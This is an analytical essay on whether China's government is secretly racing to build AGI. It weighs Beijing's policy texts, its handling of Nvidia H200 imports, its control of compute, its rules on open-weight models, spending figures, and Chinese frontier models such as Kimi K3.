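The table shows how the answer changes with the probability of an application-centred text under a hidden race. Its probability otherwise stays at 0.9.

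| Probability of the text under a hidden race | Reader who starts at 30% | Reader who starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 82% |

In the middle row, the text is equally likely whether or not the government is racing, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The bottom row assumes that a racing government would be certain to publish an application-centred text. Even then, the text adds only two points to either estimate, because a government with nothing to hide would usually have written it too. An application-centred text therefore can't be strong evidence of a secret race, however suspicious the reader is.

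The table also helps show where area specialists and technologists disagree. An area specialist might choose 0.6, because plans have to work as instructions and a real race would affect what officials are told to do. A technologist who thinks official wording need not reflect real plans might choose 0.9. Choosing 0.9 instead of 0.6 changes the result by seven or eight points, while starting at 80% instead of 30% changes it by about 50. Unless the two groups disagree far more than this about the documents, most of their disagreement comes from what they believed before reading them.

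Technologists base their starting estimate largely on what AGI would be worth, and area specialists base theirs on how Beijing has handled other technologies. Both groups can be overconfident. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls many conversations with people around the AI industry who began "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended an American strategy that depended on what China would do. Area specialists know the public record much better, but that knowledge is least useful for judging what the state has kept out of it.

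More documents would help if they were independent. After four independent texts with the probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the first reader's estimate would fall to 8% and the second's to 44%. But Chinese policy texts repeat one another. For example, a reader who counted Chongqing's 90% adoption target as separate evidence would be counting the State Council's decision twice.

The calculation also implies that if silence about AGI makes a hidden race more likely, an open mention of AGI must make it less likely. Anyone who took the silence of the AI+ opinions as a sign of concealment should therefore have become less confident of a hidden race after reading the AGI clause in the 15th plan, even though the clause also shows some interest in AGI. Someone who reads the silence as cover and the clause as a slip is treating every text as confirmation, so no text can test their theory. They need other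 evidence, such as the observable conduct that Chan proposes to watch.

### Other reasons to say little about AGI

Beijing could have reasons for writing so little about AGI that involve no secret. Each would lead it to behave differently in future.

| Explanation | What the leaders would want | What might change their wording |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | To build AGI first, in secret | Success, or exposure |
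| Doubt about the technology | Useful AI now, with research on several routes | A breakthrough that convinced them |
| Lack of chips | AGI, once they can afford to try | A much better supply of chips |
| Leaving it to companies | The benefits of AGI without the cost of a state programme | A company getting close, or failing |

Doubt about the technology has the most direct support from Chinese sources. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* documents scientists who do not think these models can lead to general AI, and cites technical research that supports their doubts. This makes it less likely that the scientists are only repeating a convenient official line, though some could be repeating it and also believe it. According to AEI, most delegates at the 2025 annual session regarded AGI as a distant goal, despite the enthusiasm of the year before.

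Chinese forecasts also have longer timelines. Chan reports that in 2025 a senior DeepSeek researcher gave a warning, unusual in China, that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years. The same year, Amodei warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. A government that accepted the DeepSeek researcher's timeline would have no obvious reason to put AGI in a plan that ends in 2030.

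But someone who doubts language models may still believe in AGI, and CSET treats such doubts as a reason for Americans to take China's alternative projects seriously. Doubters may also have high hopes for AI in general. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst, but the editor who introduces the essay finds Di less troubled by what the editor calls Xi's own "messianic" belief that AI can fix all the country's problems. A leader could hold that belief and still consider AGI a distraction.

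The doubts may also be fading. In November 2026, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies were coming to believe in AGI, though they did not yet expect superintelligence. If China's leaders came to agree with the companies, doubts would no longer explain their silence.

A shortage of chips is another possible explanation for the application wording. Leaders might believe in AGI and want it badly but see no point in announcing a goal they could not yet reach, since promising to win would risk embarrassment. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups at the AGI-Next summit put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20%. One speaker suggested that even this might be "highly optimistic".

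ChinaTalk's believer argues that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The sceptic replies that China lacks belief in AGI. American Affairs also suggests that the state may sincerely prefer applications, and cautions against assuming that it emphasizes them because it has had to settle for less than the frontier. While chips remain scarce, the documents cannot show whether the preference is sincere or forced, because either would produce plans about efficient models and wide adoption. A large increase in chip supply would reveal more, because a government that had only been waiting for chips would change its plans.

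China's leaders may be content to let companies pursue AGI. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has said that the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI is, not simply to make money. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of the 1930s. He met Premier Li Qiang weeks after MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong. Beijing can encourage such people, collect the benefits if they succeed and avoid blame if they fail. Newsmax's summary of the Wall Street Journal report similarly concluded that Alibaba's and DeepSeek's interest in AGI suggests Beijing may be keeping its options open.

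This arrangement could become a hidden race if the state began secretly paying a company to reach AGI. Such funding would be harder to hide at MiniMax or Zhipu, whose shares trade publicly, than at a private company such as DeepSeek. In early 2025 DeepSeek had no outside investors, and its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, provided all its funding.

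## What chips, money and laboratories show

Official texts leave open whether China is racing to build AGI, so in February 2026 Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposed watching what Beijing does. Chan picked three things that a government racing towards AGI would probably do: import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, take central control of computing power, and keep China's best models closed. Chan found no sign of any of them. Since then, Beijing has moved a little on all three.

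### Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia's H200 is better for training AI models than any chip made in China, though it is not Nvidia's newest. The United States barred its export to China until late 2025, when the Trump administration began licensing sales to approved customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences issued for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing was holding up the purchases by requiring its own approval. Graylin wrote in the spring that, judging by remarks from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, China had apparently bought no H200s, and that Beijing was slowing down its own laboratories.

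The policy loosened in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the government would let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of foreign chips. Analysts thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Buyers would have to explain why they could not use a Chinese chip. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but each had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

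By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. That figure comes from two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips. Later that month, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the third quarter but was no longer shipping them.

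The size of the stockpile is uncertain. At the prices Chinese buyers were paying a year earlier, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than about 100,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 went unsold, were sold in another quarter or never existed. Even a much smaller stockpile would count against the view that Beijing is in a hurry. It also weakens the idea that China's leaders say little about AGI only because they can't get the chips. Washington offered them a large supply of good chips, and they have so far accepted a small part of it.

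The main objection is that import limits also serve self-reliance. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) called the drive for a Chinese chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". Nvidia alone held 90% or more of the Chinese market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. A government that wanted AGI but expected the contest to last 15 years might well protect that industry, since Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips at any time. Jordan Schneider similarly argued on ChinaTalk that leaders with longer timelines can tell ByteDance and Alibaba to do without Nvidia's chips for a while. So the import limits are good evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AGI within two or three years, but weaker evidence about whether it wants AGI at all.

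Import figures also overstate how much H200s matter to the laboratories. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, accessed through partners abroad. People in the industry told them that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. Beijing can therefore restrict imports without halting frontier training, and a count of H200s crossing from Hong Kong leaves out the computing power that matters most.

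The July decision shows an interest in frontier models. Officials reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model). A government interested only in applications would have had little reason to reserve its best imports for training. However, total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, which is modest compared with the hundreds of thousands that American companies are putting into their data centres.

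### Who controls the computing power

Training the largest models takes many chips working together, so a state racing to AGI would probably pool its chips. In 2025, ChinaTalk's sceptic cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips the year before. That would have been enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips each, but the chips were scattered across smaller clusters, many of them underused.

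Beijing has a plan for this, the Nationwide Integrated Compute Network. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, described it in *Qiushi*. Chan concluded from the article that the network was a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources as new data centres go up inland. In February, Chan saw no sign that the state was taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

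The accounts from the Shanghai conference don't mention a takeover either, but the state now has more say over who gets chips. It decides which companies may import H200s, and Graylin and colleagues expect it to help allocate new production capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, among Huawei and other designers.

Beijing is rationing H200 chips, but a government can ration a scarce good without having a grand project for it. The allocation counts against such a project, because Beijing has given several competing companies about 10,000 chips each. Giving the chips to a single laboratory would have better suited one enormous training run.

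State computing power and the leading laboratories also remain fairly separate. Huawei's new Atlas 950 system can link as many as 8,192 of the company's chips to work as one large computer. Paul Triolo expects its first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom operators, state-owned enterprises and laboratories that need an all-Chinese system. Companies such as Moonshot would probably keep their most important training on Nvidia's chips for as long as they could get them.

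By August 2026 the state owned part of DeepSeek, and Graylin thought the company's valuation rested partly on an expectation that the state would guarantee its success. This makes it easier to imagine the government steering DeepSeek towards AGI. But central and local governments are seeking shares in many start-ups, and DeepSeek's fame alone would make it an attractive holding.

The absence of central control is also a weak indicator, because control might come late. In July, ChinaTalk's staff discussed a future in which the government learns that one company's new model far surpasses the rest, takes it for official use, and lets the company release only a weakened version. Three of them put the chance of this at 15%. Such a government would look relaxed until the breakthrough came. The lack of a takeover in 2026 therefore shows that Beijing has not begun a centralized race, but not how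 it would react if a Chinese laboratory came close to AGI.

### Open and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing such a model lets rivals abroad study it, so Chan expected a government racing to build AGI to push companies towards closed models. In February he found that Beijing was promoting open release and that the leading laboratories were still publishing their most powerful models.

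This indicator has changed the most. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. But laboratory heads at the Shanghai conference said nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. Graylin and colleagues saw three possible explanations: the companies had not yet heard about the restriction, officials disagreed about it, or the planned restriction was narrower than the reports implied.

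The proposal that followed on 16 October fits the last of these best. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that it would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology that was already public, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licences. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes outright bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

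Companies kept releasing models. Z.ai's latest was available to download within a week of the export control proposal, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state media announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

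Still, the proposal would give officials a power that a government in an AI race would want. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identified the best models as a target, and officials could later make licences harder to get. The commerce ministry instead cited the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. That reason is plausible, because the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Beijing. Public consultation closed on 15 November. If officials refuse licences under the final rules for strong models with no special hacking ability, that would be better evidence of a race than the proposal itself.

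A deeper problem with the indicator is that Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models. According to Graylin, Alibaba did it to win cloud customers and DeepSeek to attract researchers. Chan gives a similar explanation in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot ran out of computing power and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model. By publishing the model, it could let other companies run it on their own machines and still earn money from its own service. A company that badly wanted to reach AGI might also publish its models.

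Companies could also close their models for commercial reasons. Laboratory heads described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business matter, and ByteDance's Doubao has always been closed. A general move to closed models could therefore mean only that Chinese companies had found customers willing to pay.

The government's decision to permit the release of K3 is more informative than the companies' choices. Beijing could have stopped the release, but it allowed American laboratories to download the model along with everyone else. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin, interprets the official commitment to openness as implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Leaders who believed this would have had a strong reason to stop the release.

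### What the money is for

The spending figures often cited in arguments about a race cover very different things. ChinaTalk described the Bank of China and Alibaba commitments in 2025. Chan gave the figures for the state venture fund and the American companies in April 2026, and AsiaOne reported the chip order.

| Commitment | Size | Average per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | $28 billion | Loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing for the whole AI industry |
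| Alibaba, early 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI hardware |
| National venture capital guidance fund, new in 2026 | $138 billion | Not given | Several technologies; embodied AI is a key target |
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, reported October 2026 | Over $35 billion at list prices | A single order | More than 3 million lower-powered Nvidia graphics cards |
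| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, plans for 2026 | $650 billion | $650 billion | Mainly data centres and chips |

The four American companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times Alibaba's yearly average. Graylin, who counted more firms, put American commitments at over $800 billion a year. Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024, before most of this growth.

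It is unclear from these totals how much will go towards training frontier models. The Bank of China's money also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority, but ChinaTalk's sceptic doubted that cautious state banks would bet on AGI. Much of the money will be loans, which suit a data centre with paying customers better than an experiment that might fail. Alibaba's hardware will serve its cloud customers as well as its own researchers. The graphics cards are less powerful than the H200 and probably better suited to running models than to training the largest ones.

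The American totals also include cloud services and inference, so they overstate spending on the pursuit of AGI. The ratio between the two countries' frontier training budgets could be larger or smaller than nine to one.

Private spending is poor evidence of what China's leaders want. Chinese companies have less capital than their American rivals and can't freely buy the best chips, so they would spend less even if they were just as eager. State spending is better evidence. Beijing has put large sums into chip manufacturing, including $47 billion in the third round of its main semiconductor fund, and into a venture fund with robotics among its main targets. Both could help China reach AGI eventually. But if the government thought large models were about to produce AGI, it would probably have paid for at least one giant training cluster, and no such project is publicly known.

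### What company heads want

Liang Wenfeng has said "Our destination is AGI", and other leaders of Chinese AI companies have voiced similar ambitions. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, has spoken of research on superintelligence and of aiming "to lead the world".

Some of them also have specific ideas about how to reach AGI. In 2025, Liang said that DeepSeek was betting on three routes: mathematics and coding, multimodality, and natural language. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes building a "brain" that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet so that it can act in the world and learn from the results. Zhang's plan closely resembles proposals from several Chinese scientists with no commercial stake, although, as Qian points out, sceptics could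 dismiss his account as marketing because he gave it shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public.

Eddie Wu's reason for wanting AGI is commercial. He argues that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in history. Someone could accept that argument without caring whether China or the United States built AGI first.

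Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally think of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. Graylin contrasts this with American talk of conscious or godlike machines. The two views differ, but AI that could do all human work would meet most American definitions of AGI, so the Chinese goal is more ambitious than it sounds.

Other business leaders have different goals. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China should use AI to solve practical problems, and contrasts this with an American pursuit of AGI to answer philosophical questions. Huawei also has better standing with China's leadership than most AI start-ups. When Xi met business leaders in early 2025, executives from hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD had the most prestigious seats.

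Liang attended that meeting and also met Premier Li Qiang, reportedly to discuss the annual work report. The report included a passage on AI+, large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's sceptic remarked that if Liang had hoped to persuade the premier to push for AGI, he seems to have failed. One meeting can't prove much, but it shows why a founder's ambitions are unreliable evidence of what the leaders want, even when the founder has access to those leaders.

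Companies' statements can also understate how relevant their work is to AGI. MiniMax's Chinese peers widely regard it as a purely commercial company, although its founder talks about AGI. In February 2026, the company announced that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Many American researchers would see this as a step towards AI that improves itself, but Qian notes that MiniMax did not describe it that way. Coding tools save money whatever a company believes about AGI. Counting mentions of AGI would therefore miss some of the work most relevant to it.

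### Institutes that pursue AGI

State-backed laboratories are closer to the government than private companies, and several openly pursue AGI. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, thinks emotions and language are the true embodiment of human intelligence. BIGAI researchers build AI with physical bodies so that it can live alongside people and form its own values from their example. Another state-affiliated laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, predicted that world models would become the main route to AGI in 2026.

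Some work at the Shanghai Innovation Institute looks more like Silicon Valley's. In September 2025, the institute published research on a system, which it called a "self-evolving closed loop", that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the results back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented the research in terms of the state's AI+ adoption targets and did not mention recursive self-improvement.

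Qian sees a pattern of scientists at state-backed laboratories interpreting the AI+ initiative creatively to justify the research they want to do. If so, official wording and laboratory work can differ without anyone in Beijing planning to deceive. The scientists have adopted their funders' vocabulary, much as an American physicist might mention national security in a grant application.

Public funding for these institutes doesn't show that the leaders have made AGI a priority. A large state pays for many kinds of science, and local governments have their own reasons to want an institute with a fashionable name. BIGAI's approach of learning large tasks from little data also needs fewer chips than training large language models, so Beijing can support it without using much of its scarcest resource.

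Press reports name ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek as receiving H200 chips, or as likely to receive them. If the leadership had chosen the AGI institutes to win a race to AGI, it would probably have put them among the first to receive these chips. The institutes may have other sources of computing power, but in the public record Beijing has given the best imported chips to commercial companies.

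Some scientists with their own theories of AGI do reach China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, thinks AGI must do more than process data. According to Qian, Zheng expects it to sense its physical and social surroundings and adapt its behavior to them. The lecture may not have covered these views, but the invitation fits Qian's account of ideas moving slowly from scientists to the top leaders.

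### Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, changed many Americans' opinions about how far China was from the frontier. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July, the day of Xi's speech in Shanghai. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Scientific American reported that in Moonshot's tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, to GPT-5.6 Sol. In mid-August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) noted that only two Claude models ranked above K3 on the Vals Index, an independent comparison.

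Aqib Zakaria said on ChinaTalk that people in American AI had thought they were pulling further ahead, and that the two models had proved them wrong. Schneider added that K3 still fell short of Anthropic's Mythos, which was much better at hacking.

An article in The Wire China attributes the surprise to a mistake in reasoning. Analysts saw Beijing concentrate on using AI for economic growth and took this as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled". Their readers then assumed that Chinese laboratories weren't working at the frontier or had fallen far behind.

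Chinese companies had not given up on frontier models, and the article is right that the AI+ opinions don't show that they had. A State Council directive about factories and clinics is evidence of what the state wants from officials, and Moonshot's researchers don't take their goals from it.

But many area specialists had not drawn that conclusion. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke denied in The Wire China in 2025 that China was racing to AGI, but they also credited Zhipu and DeepSeek with matching the best Western models' performance in 2024. Their denial was about China's leaders and their advisers. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu's claim is easier to challenge, because they wrote that "China" was far less concerned with surpassing humans, without distinguishing the government from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

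Chan's description of several simultaneous races needs some revision. *China is running multiple AI races*, which he published with Brookings in March, argues that Chinese developers are competing on other measures of progress because of their constraints and Beijing's priorities. His April testimony discusses efficiency, adoption, the use of AI in physical machines and the drive for self-sufficiency in chips. K3 fits parts of this well, because Moonshot published it for others to adopt and had designed earlier models to save memory and computing power.

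Yet K3 also competes directly with the best American models on general ability, so "different races" is an incomplete description. Efficiency and capability aren't really separate races either, because a laboratory that gets more from each chip can sell a cheaper model or train a more capable one. Moonshot appears to have done both.

The models are also weak evidence of what China can do with its own hardware. Moonshot allegedly trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in South-East Asia, according to Graylin and colleagues, though Zhipu trained a version of GLM 5.2 on Huawei chips.

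Some of the Chinese models' ability may also come from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. This suggests that Beijing tolerates the practice, but it doesn't suggest that Beijing organizes it. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognize as genuine. Companies that distill leading models are trying to keep up, but their aim might be to reach AGI or just to keep their customers.

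K3 and GLM 5.2 refute the claim that Chinese companies lack frontier ambitions, and they make it hard to argue that the American lead was steadily growing. They are consistent with Chan's judgement in April that the best American models were at least several months ahead, though the margin looked thinner by August. They are also consistent with the claim that China has no Manhattan Project for AGI, since Moonshot, a private start-up that had raised $1 billion from Alibaba by early 2025, got close to the frontier without one.

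Chan told Congress in April that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. This is his firmest claim about the leadership, and it also needs softening, because about a month earlier the legislature had adopted a plan for officials to explore paths towards AGI. The chips, the money and the continued release of open models support a more careful claim, that Beijing has so far not been willing to give up much else to achieve AGI.
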